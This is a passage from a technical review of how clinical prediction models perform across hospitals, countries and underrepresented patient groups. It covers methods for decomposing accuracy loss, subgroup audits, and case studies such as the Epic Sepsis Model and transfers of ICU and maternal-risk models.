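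Calibration varied much more. On average there were 5% fewer cases of heart failure than the model predicted, but the prediction interval for a new practice ran from 36% fewer to 41% more. A version with 66 coefficients instead of eight was no better at ranking patients, and its interval was wider, from 43% fewer to 53% more. An average over sites would have hidden this variation. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) therefore ask researchers to report how much performance varies between sites. Their reporting guideline, TRIPOD-Cluster, is set out in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*.

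The prediction interval assumes that the new site comes from the same population of sites as those in the study, so it applies to another English practice but not to a clinic in Hangzhou. Everyone in the study was at least 55, so none of the 225 rounds tested the model on people of 40. The method also needs a fair number of sites. With only four, as in the main comparison by Rockenschaub and colleagues, the usual value of t rises from 1.97 to 4.3, and the estimate of τ is very imprecise.

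### Leaving out one patient group

In a leave-one-group-out test, researchers remove every member of a group from the training data, train the model on the remaining patients, and test it on the group they removed. This simulates the group's absence from the training data while keeping the hospital the same.

Removing a group also makes the training set smaller, which lowers accuracy by itself. To separate this from the effect of the group's absence, researchers need a control model trained on the same number of patients, drawn at random from all groups. The figures below are invented. All three models are tested on the same held-out women.

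| Training set | Men | Women | AUROC for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0.82 |
| No women | 6,000 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Equal-size control | 3,600 | 2,400 | 0.81 |

Leaving women out of the training data lowers the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.76. In the control, removing 4,000 patients regardless of sex lowers it by 0.01, so the other 0.05 comes from the absence of women. Without the control, a researcher would attribute the whole drop of 0.06 to their absence. For a rare outcome, the control should also match the number of events, because removing a group with a high death rate takes away a larger share of the deaths than of the patients.

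The group's data must also stay out of every earlier step, including the choice of predictors and the calculation of averages used to fill in missing values. Otherwise some information about the group leaks into the model.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) ran an experiment of this kind outside medicine in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They used US census data to predict whether people had a job. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate in the general population. A new model trained on a larger sample of people of all ages was 73% accurate. The paper doesn't describe a comparison using training samples of equal size, so the seven-point difference combines the effect of leaving out older people with the effect of using a smaller sample.

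A leave-one-group-out test probably understates the fall in accuracy for groups whose care is organised differently. Women removed from a Boston database still had their blood tested in the same laboratory as the men, whereas children in another hospital would be treated with different equipment and routines. Researchers also need data on a group to run the test on it.

### Dividing a fall between case mix and changed relations

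After measuring a fall in accuracy, researchers want to know how much of it comes from a different mix of patients and how much from a changed relation between predictors and outcome. Reweighting the old data may help if the mix of patients has changed, but they usually need new data if the relation has changed.

Debray and colleagues first measure how much two samples differ. They fit a logistic regression, called the membership model, that predicts whether a patient belongs to the original sample or the new one from the patient's predictor values and outcome. If this model's AUROC is near 0.5, the samples are nearly indistinguishable. They also compare the mean and spread of L, the clinical model's weighted sum of predictors. A wider spread makes patients easier to rank, as explained earlier. They then assess the clinical model's performance and interpret it in light of these differences.

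The example is a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg veins, built on 1,295 primary care patients and tested on three other samples. The last column compares the observed odds of a clot with the odds the model predicted.

| Sample | Patients | Membership AUROC | Clinical model's AUROC | Observed odds ÷ predicted odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,295 | – | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Primary care, first | 791 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
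| Primary care, second | 1,028 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Hospital | 1,756 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.90 |

The model was least accurate at ranking patients by risk in the sample most like the original. It ranked them better in the two less similar samples, where L was more spread out. Its predicted risks were too high in the first primary care sample, although the recorded characteristics of those patients were similar to those of the original patients, and too low in the hospital sample. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacked important predictors, especially for the hospital patients.

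The membership model detects only differences in recorded variables, and it does not measure how much of a fall in accuracy each cause explains. It also needs individual records from the original patients, which outside testers often lack. As a partial substitute, Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of L. The method is of little use for a group missing from the training data. If a prediction model was trained only on adults, for example, age alone separates them perfectly from children, so the membership AUROC is 1 whether or not the prediction model works for children.

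**A two-part split.** Other methods do give amounts. Write R₀(x) for the model's average error among training-population patients with predictor values x, and R₁(x) for its average error among new patients with the same values. E₀ and E₁ are averages over the two populations. Then:

E₁[R₁] − E₀[R₀] = (E₁[R₀] − E₀[R₀]) + E₁[R₁ − R₀]

The first bracket is the effect of case mix, with the old error rates kept and only the share of each kind of patient changed. The last term is the effect of the changed relation between predictors and outcome, averaged over the new patients. The formula works for error rates and log loss, which are averages over patients, but not directly for the AUROC, which compares pairs of patients.

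Suppose 20% of patients at a model's home hospital are unstable, and the model misclassifies 5% of stable patients and 20% of unstable ones. Its overall error rate is 8%. At a new hospital, half the patients are unstable, and the model misclassifies 5% of stable patients and 30% of unstable ones, for an overall error rate of 17.5%. If the error rate in each group had stayed the same, the new mix of patients would have raised the overall rate to 12.5%. The change in case mix accounts for 4.5 points of the rise, and the changed relation between predictors and outcome accounts for the other 5.

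These amounts depend on the order of the steps. If the relation changes first, while the case mix is still that of the home hospital, the error rate rises by only 2 points, and the change in case mix then adds 7.5. Both calculations are correct, so a published split is hard to interpret unless the paper states which order it used.

**A three-part split.** If the home hospital had treated no unstable patients, R₀ would not exist for them and the two-part formula would break down. Cai and colleagues get round this by comparing the relations only among kinds of patients that both populations contain. They define a shared population S in which a patient's values x have a frequency proportional to

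p₀(x) × p₁(x) / (p₀(x) + p₁(x))

where p₀ and p₁ are the frequencies of those values in the training and new populations. The fall then has three parts:

E₁[R₁] − E₀[R₀] = (E_S[R₀] − E₀[R₀]) + E_S[R₁ − R₀] + (E₁[R₁] − E_S[R₁])

The first part of the fall in accuracy comes from a larger share of patients who were already hard to predict in training. The second comes from a change in how patients' characteristics relate to their outcomes, among the kinds of patients found in both the training data and the new data. The third comes from patients who were rare or missing in training. In the example of stable and unstable patients, the three parts are roughly 2, 3 and 4.5 points.

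Cai and colleagues estimate these weights by training a second model to distinguish the two populations. It is much like a membership model but does not use the outcome. If it gives a patient a probability π of being new (after adjustment for sample sizes), that patient's weight in S is proportional to π for a training patient and 1 − π for a new one. Patients whom the model confidently assigns to the population they came from get almost no weight. The method assumes that the populations overlap enough to estimate the weights, and that outcomes are available for at least a modest sample of new patients.

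When a group is absent from the training data, its members have no weight in S, so their errors all go into the last part. That correctly identifies them as unfamiliar, but it cannot show whether their characteristics relate to risk in the same way as everyone else's. Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data and satellite images, not on patients. In the census experiment, the method attributed most of the fall to unfamiliar people when the training data had nobody over 25. When older people were rare but present, more of the fall went to the first part, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

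**Finding the groups and variables responsible.** The average fall in accuracy can hide a much larger fall in one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use statistical tests to look for such groups. The user chooses a minimum group size and a tolerable loss of accuracy. The method uses one part of the data to find a candidate group and the rest to test it, because testing a group on the data that suggested it would exaggerate the loss. Further tests check whether changes in one or a few variables could explain the loss.

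Singh and colleagues applied this to a readmission model that moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The tests pointed to the number of emergency department visits as an explanation for both changed case mix and a changed relation. The two hospitals had extracted this variable differently, and after the team corrected the difference, the method no longer found a significant loss from case mix in any subgroup.

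As this case shows, none of these splits isolates the effect of a change in how data are recorded. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) explains that such a change alters both the apparent case mix and the apparent relation between predictors and outcome. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a sepsis model barely improves after researchers reweight the data, because hospitals had changed how they measured vital signs.

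The tests of Singh and colleagues also have limited power. In one simulation with 8,000 patients from each population, the tests detected a harmful change in a relation between variables in 56% of runs. A variable remains a possible explanation unless the test rules it out, so small datasets tend to leave more possible explanations.

### Overall scores and small groups

If a model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, and women are 6% of patients, its overall error rate is 0.94 × 10% + 0.06 × 20% = 10.6%. A hospital that saw only this figure would have no reason to suspect that the error rate for women was twice the rate for men.

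The AUROC can hide even more. If men and women have the same event rate, only 0.36% of the pairs it compares consist of two women. If the AUROC among women were 0.5, no better than chance, instead of 0.85, those pairs would lower the overall AUROC by about 0.001. Pairs of one man and one woman would probably lower it somewhat further.

Researchers can report each group separately, but then they often have too few events. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the standard error of an AUROC of A with n₁ patients who had the event and n₂ who did not:

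SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For a group with 30 deaths, 570 survivors and an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is 0.049. The 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.90, which covers both a mediocre model and an excellent one.

Adding survivors barely narrows the interval. With twice as many, it would still be about 0.70 to 0.90, while doubling the deaths to 60 would narrow it to about 0.73 to 0.87. Narrowing it to 0.05 on either side of the estimate would take about 110 deaths, or some 2,200 patients at a 5% death rate. Sensitivity is just as hard to estimate precisely. If an alert flags 24 of 30 patients who die, the estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on each side.

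When confidence intervals are wide, a real gap in accuracy may not reach statistical significance, and a chance gap may look alarming, especially if researchers test many groups. Researchers who test 32 groups at the usual 5% threshold should expect one or two false findings even if the model works equally well for every group.

### Subgroup audits

A subgroup audit systematically compares a model's errors across groups. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built one and tried to make it fail. They used entirely synthetic data, so they knew the true gaps between groups. They simulated 16 prediction tasks and divided patients in 15 ways, including by race, sex, age, income and insurance. Their main measure was the gap between two groups in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever gap was larger.

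Statistical significance was a poor guide to the size of a gap. A ranking of the 15 divisions by how often each produced a significant result had a correlation of only 0.56 with the size of the gaps. Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the test could have detected raised the correlation to 0.78. For true positive rates, that minimum depends on the number of patients with the event in the smaller group. An audit should therefore report the minimum detectable gap next to each result, because a finding of "no significant difference" means little if the test could have detected only gaps of 30 points or more.

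An audit can also fail without warning. One component of Roy and colleagues' audit was designed to identify why a gap arose by changing variables thought to stand in for group membership. It identified the right cause in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong variables, it found the cause in none of 48 cases, and its output gave no sign of trouble. The data were synthetic, so these rates may not carry over to hospital records, but the same kind of failure could happen there.

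### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

Audits can compare only groups that the records identify. Subgroup discovery methods look for other groups by sorting patients into clusters and checking the model's accuracy in each.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for hidden subgroups in a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays to test a model that detects an enlarged heart. A separate, general-purpose image model turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a clustering method used these numbers and the heart model's predictions to sort the X-rays into 15 groups. The heart model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex, race or the angle of the X-ray.

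Part of this difference comes from the method. The group with the lowest accuracy consisted largely of patients for whom the model had predicted an enlarged heart. Almost any model will have a high false positive rate among patients it has flagged. In that group, the model caught 98% of enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other patients. Its accuracy was 0.61 mainly because 61% of the group had the condition. Other groups are more informative, such as one with many pacemakers, where accuracy was 0.76.

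Some clusters had no clear explanation in the recorded information. Two clusters with similar profiles differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity. Doctors could investigate this difference, but they could not yet recognise the groups at the bedside.

Better evidence comes from a test with a known answer. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added two kinds of artificial mark to X-rays so that a model would learn to rely on them, and gave the discovery method no labels for either. The method found groups whose gaps in accuracy matched the true hidden ones. On real photographs of skin lesions, it found a group of 738 in which the classifier was 5% accurate. Both papers used images, and intensive care records may not cluster as neatly because they have missing values and irregular timing. Discovery methods also cannot find a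 group with no members in the test data.

### Synthetic patients

If a group has too few patients to test a prediction model on, a generative model could produce synthetic patients like them. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, tested this on intensive care records from MIMIC-III and eICU. They divided patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity. In each group, they used 80% of the real patients to calculate a reference AUROC and the other 20% as a small test set. They then checked whether a large synthetic cohort gave an AUROC closer to the reference than the small test set did. The table shows the average error in AUROC.

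| Task | Small real test set | Synthetic patients |
|---|---|---|
| ICU death, eICU | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| ICU death, MIMIC-III | 0.142 | 0.081 |
| Stay over 3 days, eICU | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| Stay over 3 days, MIMIC-III | 0.067 | 0.042 |

In 72% to 84% of groups, depending on the task, synthetic patients from the best generator gave scores closer to the reference than the small real test set did. This comparison favours the synthetic patients because Ibrahim and colleagues trained the generator on the records that supplied the reference scores, which included five times as many members of each group as the small test set. A hospital with only the small set could not train such a generator. For a group with no records, a generator would have to extrapolate from other patients, and the score would depend on how accurate that extrapolation was.

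### Records without outcomes

Hospitals often have many patient records but few confirmed outcomes, either because someone must check each case by hand or because the outcomes haven't happened yet. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) estimate accuracy using records both with and without confirmed outcomes. They run several prediction models on every patient and estimate how the combined scores are distributed among patients with and without the event. This gives each patient without a confirmed outcome a probability of having had the event. They then draw outcomes from these probabilities many times and average the resulting accuracy figures.

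With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled records, the method estimated AUROC to within 0.036 on average in tests that covered hospital outcomes in MIMIC-IV, online comments and molecules. In MIMIC-IV, it reduced the error of performance estimates by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using the labelled records alone. This advantage shrinks as the number of labelled records grows. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled patients come from the same population, so it suits a small group at a hospital that has already confirmed some outcomes, but not a group with no confirmed outcomes.

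*Beyond the Training Distribution* takes on the harder case of a new hospital with no outcomes at all. It estimates the model's error there from patients at the original site:

E₁[error] = E₀[(p₁(X) / p₀(X)) × (D / π(X)) × error]

The first ratio gives more weight to kinds of patients who are more common at the new hospital than at the original site. If people over 85 are 2% of the original patients and 20% of the new ones, each original patient over 85 counts ten times. The second ratio corrects for missing outcomes. D is 1 if the original site recorded the patient's outcome and 0 if not, and π(X) is the probability of a recorded outcome for a patient with values X. The paper combines this weighting with a direct model of the error, so that mistakes in either affect the estimate less. In experiments with eICU and synthetic data, the estimates tracked the true error better than methods that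 corrected for only one of the two problems.

The formula assumes that patients with the same recorded values have the same risk at both hospitals, and that whether the original hospital recorded an outcome depends only on those values. Of the two parts of the split, it estimates the effect of case mix and takes the effect of a changed relation to be zero. It also requires that no kind of patient be far more common at the new hospital than at the original one. For a group absent from the original hospital, p₀ is zero and the first ratio is infinite.

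## Results when models move to new hospitals and countries

Models usually rank patients less well at a new hospital than at the one where they were built, but the size of the loss varies widely. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) looked for every study published in English before December 2023 that used machine learning and routine records to predict whether an adult in intensive care would deteriorate within a week. They found 572, of which only 84 (14.7%) had tested the model on patients from a geographically separate hospital. Such tests became more common over time, rising from 2 of 28 studies in 2018 to 32 of 134 in 2022.

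### The average loss in intensive care

Of the 84 studies, 82 reported an AUROC for both the original and the new patients. On average, it was 0.037 lower for the new patients, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.027 to 0.052. For a model with an AUROC of 0.85 on its original patients, that drop is about a tenth of its advantage over chance (0.5). The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases, rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%, and changed by 0.05 or less in the rest.

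Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, a much wider spread than chance would produce. The largest loss would turn a nearly perfect model into a poor one. Almost half the results lost more than 0.05, so the median loss must have been close to 0.05, which is larger than the average of 0.037. The statistical method limited the influence of extreme results, so a few very large losses hardly affect that average. Models that predicted death lost about as much as models that predicted other outcomes.

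The gains bring the average loss closer to zero, but they are not evidence that the models transfer well. Rockenschaub and colleagues argue that a model should not perform notably better at a hospital it was not trained on, and that when one does, the new patients are probably easier to rank. For example, the sepsis model described earlier scored higher on MIMIC-IV than on eICU but still fell short of a local benchmark. If more studies had reported such a benchmark, the average shortfall might have been larger than 0.037.

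The average also measures only how well models rank patients. In a 2019 public competition to predict sepsis, the AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital. The competition also used a utility score based on whether predictions came between 12 hours before the onset of sepsis and 3 hours after it. On that score, the models did worse at the new hospital than if they had made no predictions. The review could not pool such measures because too few studies reported them.

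Of these 84 studies, 70 used data from MIMIC, which covers one hospital in Boston, or eICU, which covers a group of other American hospitals. Thirty-six used no other data. Researchers around the world were therefore largely testing whether their models worked at the same American hospitals. Fifteen studies used Chinese data and 15 used European data, but the review lists no source in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Only 14 studies used neither MIMIC nor eICU, which is too few to compare data sources reliably.

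The 488 models without an external test might lose more performance at new sites. According to the review, researchers who plan to test a model elsewhere have a reason to build one that works well there, so the tested models may be better than the rest.

### Transfers between four databases

Studies in the review defined their patients and outcomes differently, so their performance losses are hard to compare. In a 2023 experiment, Rockenschaub and colleagues avoided much of this problem by converting four databases to a common format. Besides the models of ICU death described earlier, they built networks for kidney injury and sepsis that predicted every hour whether the condition would begin within the next six hours. They trained separate networks on each database and tested every network on all four.

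The databases had very different event rates, as the table shows.

| Database | Death in ICU | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb (Netherlands) | 15.8% | 18.6% | 4.2% |
| HiRID (Switzerland) | 8.5% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| eICU (US) | 5.5% | 37.9% | 4.7% |
| MIMIC-IV (US) | 7.3% | 41.7% | 5.6% |

On patients from the database they were trained on, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.842 to 0.861 for death, 0.826 to 0.885 for kidney injury and 0.741 to 0.816 for sepsis. AUROC generally fell on the other databases. The kidney injury model trained on Dutch patients had the largest drop, 0.210, on American patients in eICU. Models trained on either American database transferred better, especially to the other American one, and training on several databases together reduced the drops.

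The Dutch and American patients differed in ways that could explain the worst result. Most AUMCdb stays were surgical, while 79% of eICU stays were medical, and kidney injury was twice as common in eICU. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that European units may treat sicker patients, so a model trained there has few milder cases to learn from. The death rates are consistent with this. But eICU also supplied eight times as many stays as AUMCdb for the kidney injury task, and from many hospitals instead of one, which may also explain why its models transferred better. Some of the difference in kidney injury rates may come from how completely each hospital recorded the condition.

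### Six American health systems

A model can also lose accuracy between hospitals in the same country that store their records in the same format. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) used 153,821 hospital stays at the University of Kansas Medical Center to build a model that estimates, using decision trees, the risk of kidney injury within 48 hours for adults throughout the hospital. They tested the model at five other American health systems. All six belonged to a research network with a standard data format and quarterly quality checks.

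For moderate or severe injury, the AUROC was 0.81 for later patients in Kansas and ranged from 0.68 to 0.80 at the other five systems. For injury of any severity, the size of the loss again depended heavily on the baseline. At one system, the imported model scored 0.71, which was 0.05 below its score of 0.76 in Kansas but 0.12 below the 0.83 achieved by a model refitted to that system's own patients.

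Song and colleagues traced part of the problem to the way hospitals coded drugs. The second most important predictor in the Kansas model was a code for injected vancomycin, an antibiotic linked to kidney injury. None of the other five systems used that code, because they recorded the same drug at different levels of detail. Their patients may well have received vancomycin, but the model could not detect it. Of 38,920 variables in the Kansas data, only 1,933 were available at all six systems.

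Other differences were in the patients or their measurements. People aged 66 or over accounted for 36% of stays in Kansas and 60% at one of the other systems. Higher levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, were associated with a higher risk of kidney injury at one system and a lower risk at another. The team found that one of these two systems recorded consistently higher haemoglobin levels among patients with moderate or severe injury, but could not establish why.

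### The Epic Sepsis Model

Few of the models described so far have guided patient care, but the Epic Sepsis Model has at hundreds of American hospitals. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released the first version, a logistic regression, in 2018. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of only 0.63 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

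Moving to a new hospital was only one reason for the gap. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was imprecise. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from detecting that doctors already suspected infection.

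Later evaluations confirmed that the first version of Epic's sepsis model was weak on average but found large differences between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies, one of which reported on nine hospitals separately, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in individual external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's model for unplanned readmission performed better, with a pooled AUROC of 0.70, close to the 0.73 Epic had reported.

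Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses decision trees and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals train it on their own patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran in the background on the same patients.

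All four systems had tuned the second version to their own past patients before the test, so the results don't show how well an unchanged model transfers. Even with this tuning, accuracy varied between the systems.

| Health system | AUROC | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 38.9% | 14 | 13% |
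| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 44.2% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 71.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 60.3% | 35 | 20% |

Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that is already developing when patients arrive than sepsis that begins later in their stay. This would explain the lower scores at Michigan and Oregon, two specialist centres with complex patients and longer stays. If so, local training cannot remove the difference, because some hospitals have harder cases. The alert threshold doesn't transfer between hospitals either. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases, so a threshold of 35 borrowed from MetroHealth would have missed many more.

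These AUROCs are also among the more favourable that the study measured. The study calculated them per encounter, although the model updates its score every 15 minutes. When the team judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86. The figures also exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, according to Epic, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

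### A review of models in clinical use

Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, asked whether models approved for or used in clinical practice stay accurate outside the settings where they were developed. They found 510 studies of such models published up to January 2024. Only 171 of these studies, with 209,772 patients, gave enough information on both the patients and the model's accuracy. They measured accuracy as the percentage of correct answers, and within each study the models and the clinicians judged the same cases.

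| Setting | AI models | Clinicians | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country or city of development | 82.9% | 77.3% | +5.6 points |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% | −2.2 points |
| High- and upper-middle-income countries | 81.6% | 77.5% | +4.1 points |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | −5.5 points |

On these figures, models lose their advantage over clinicians when used outside the place where they were developed. The clinicians' accuracy, a rough control for case difficulty, was only one point lower elsewhere, while the models' accuracy was almost nine points lower, so harder cases are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

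The figures for home and elsewhere come from different studies, not from the same models tested in both places, so the models tested elsewhere may have been older or may have dealt with diseases that suit AI less well. "Elsewhere" could mean another continent or just another city. Clinicians averaged 77.8% across all studies, which is higher than their average in either group (77.3% and 76.3%), so the overall average and the split cannot cover the same studies with the same weights.

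The review also has limited bearing on outcome prediction. Scans, endoscopy, tissue slides and other diagnostic tests were the inputs for 81.1% of the models. Most models were therefore identifying a disease the patient already had, not estimating the probability of a later event. A new scanner can make such a model less accurate, but differences in how often nurses record vital signs or when doctors order blood tests are less likely to affect it.

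The results by race are even harder to interpret. Models outperformed clinicians by 3.9 points for White and Asian patients, but only by 0.5 points for Black and multiracial patients. When a study did not report race, Chen and colleagues inferred it from the country. Some of the apparent difference between races may therefore reflect differences between countries, such as in their hospitals and equipment.

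Chen and colleagues describe models as performing on a par with clinicians in underrepresented populations, because the differences were not statistically significant. This conclusion is too strong for lower-middle-income countries, where the models trailed clinicians by 5.5 points. Those countries supplied 4.9% of the patient cohorts, or about eight studies, which is too few to tell equal performance from a serious deficit. No study came from a low-income country.

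### Tests in poorer countries

A 2026 study in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies* provides a more direct test. Researchers trained a model on public datasets, mostly from Asia, to identify pregnant women at high risk of complications, then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. The model used simple predictors: age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose, temperature and three values calculated from the circulation measurements. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.865.

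The model's AUROC was still high at 0.865, but its predicted probabilities had become unreliable. The expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted and observed risk, rose from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points. At a threshold that correctly classified 80% of the women not at high risk, the model identified 74.5% of the high-risk women, down from 95.7%.

In the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was only 0.581. This group had about 127 women, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.430 to 0.732, so the model could have been anywhere from useless to fair. Some drop in AUROC is also expected when patients have similar values on an important predictor. The false-positive rate of 66.7% is a more practical concern, because the model flagged two-thirds of the women in this group who were not at high risk, and each could take up scarce staff time.

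The choice of training data mattered about as much as the move to Nigeria. Models trained on one public collection scored 0.920 on the Nigerian records, while those trained on another scored 0.816. The researchers also removed 1,987 duplicate records from their sources, which left 1,524 for comparison with the Nigerian data. If duplicates remain when developers split a public dataset at random, the same record can appear in both the training and test sets. This can inflate the internal score and make it a poor baseline for comparison with results elsewhere.

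*Predicting complications in hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* tested another existing pregnancy model, which predicts perinatal death, in Ghana. The patients were women with high blood pressure disorders who entered hospital between 26 and 34 weeks of pregnancy. The researchers considered the model's performance poor. They suggested several possible causes, including different patients, different treatment, and overfitting in the original model, but could not determine which was responsible.

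### Models that transferred with little loss

Models often transfer well too. In the 2025 review, about half the results improved or fell by no more than 0.05. The Kansas kidney injury model lost only 0.01 for moderate or severe injury at the best of its five new systems. Rockenschaub and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that looked for losses within eICU. In one, which divided the hospitals into American regions, models already worked well across regions. In the other, researchers had difficulty finding hospitals where models failed.

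Some reports of successful transfer rest on too few patients to rule out a loss in performance. *Development and validation of a nomogram for early prediction of sepsis-induced coagulopathy* presents a model that predicts blood-clotting problems in sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.783 on its training data and 0.782 on a separate validation set. The validation set had only 150 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC ran from 0.708 to 0.856. The result is compatible with no loss or with a loss of 0.07.

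Another sepsis model did better abroad than at home. *Predictive model for daily risk alerts in sepsis patients in the ICU* reports an AUROC for death of 0.73 among 417 patients at a hospital in the researchers' own country and 0.84 among 2,069 American patients in MIMIC-IV. The researchers credit the larger American sample and its more even balance of deaths and survivors, but neither would normally raise the AUROC. A more likely reason is that the two datasets defined death differently. The home data recorded whether patients were alive at discharge, while the American data counted patients as dead if they had a recorded date of death. By these definitions, 16% of the home patients and 58% of the American patients died.

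A study from Bangladesh found that a model's performance fell only slightly between hospitals in the same city. Das, Kundu and Tanny (2026), in *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka*, used records of 1,782 patients from four hospitals to build a logistic regression model of death. Its AUROC was 0.769 on the patients used to fit it. When the team left out each hospital in turn and pooled the predictions, the AUROC was 0.753, with a range of 0.722 to 0.777 across hospitals. Calibration was also good. Some of the 0.016 drop is probably overfitting, because the first figure comes from the model's own training patients, so the drop from changing hospitals may be smaller.

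However, the four hospitals had unusually similar recorded death rates, ranging from 42.7% to 43.6%. Even if all four had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a wider spread more than 99% of the time. The public dataset also had no missing values, which is rare for hospital records, and Das and colleagues could not find out how its creators had cleaned it. These features make it doubtful that the test captured the usual differences between hospitals.

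If the data are sound, cancer stage, the main predictor, may explain the good result. Recorded mortality rose from 16.3% in stage I to 79.2% in stage IV, and surgery was the only other predictor clearly related to death. Doctors assign stage by shared international rules, so it is more likely to mean the same thing at a new hospital than a local drug code or the timing of a blood test.

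## Results for women, children and other groups missing or rare in training data

When a model is used at a new hospital, the patients, staff and records all change, so researchers who want to know whether it serves a particular group badly need to compare groups within one hospital or deliberately leave the group out of the training data. Researchers can make the first kind of comparison with a model of kidney injury in American veterans, because women made up a small share of its training data and researchers tested it at two health systems.

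### The veterans' kidney injury model

In 2019 DeepMind published a neural network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. DeepMind trained and tested it on the records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients, about 94% of them men. Its AUROC of 0.921 was higher than any earlier model's, but it predicted only 44.8% of injuries in women, compared with 56.0% in men.

That difference doesn't prove that the model ranked women badly. Women in VA hospitals develop kidney injury less often than men, so even a model that estimated every risk correctly would place fewer of them above a shared alert threshold. Comparing AUROC by sex would avoid this problem, but DeepMind had not released the model for others to test.

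Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore built a similar model in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*. They used the first hospital stay of 278,813 veterans admitted to 118 VA hospitals between October 2016 and September 2017. The VA's computing platform could not train neural networks efficiently, so they based theirs on another model that DeepMind had tested, a set of boosted decision trees with an AUROC of 0.889. In boosting, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They stopped training at 160 trees.

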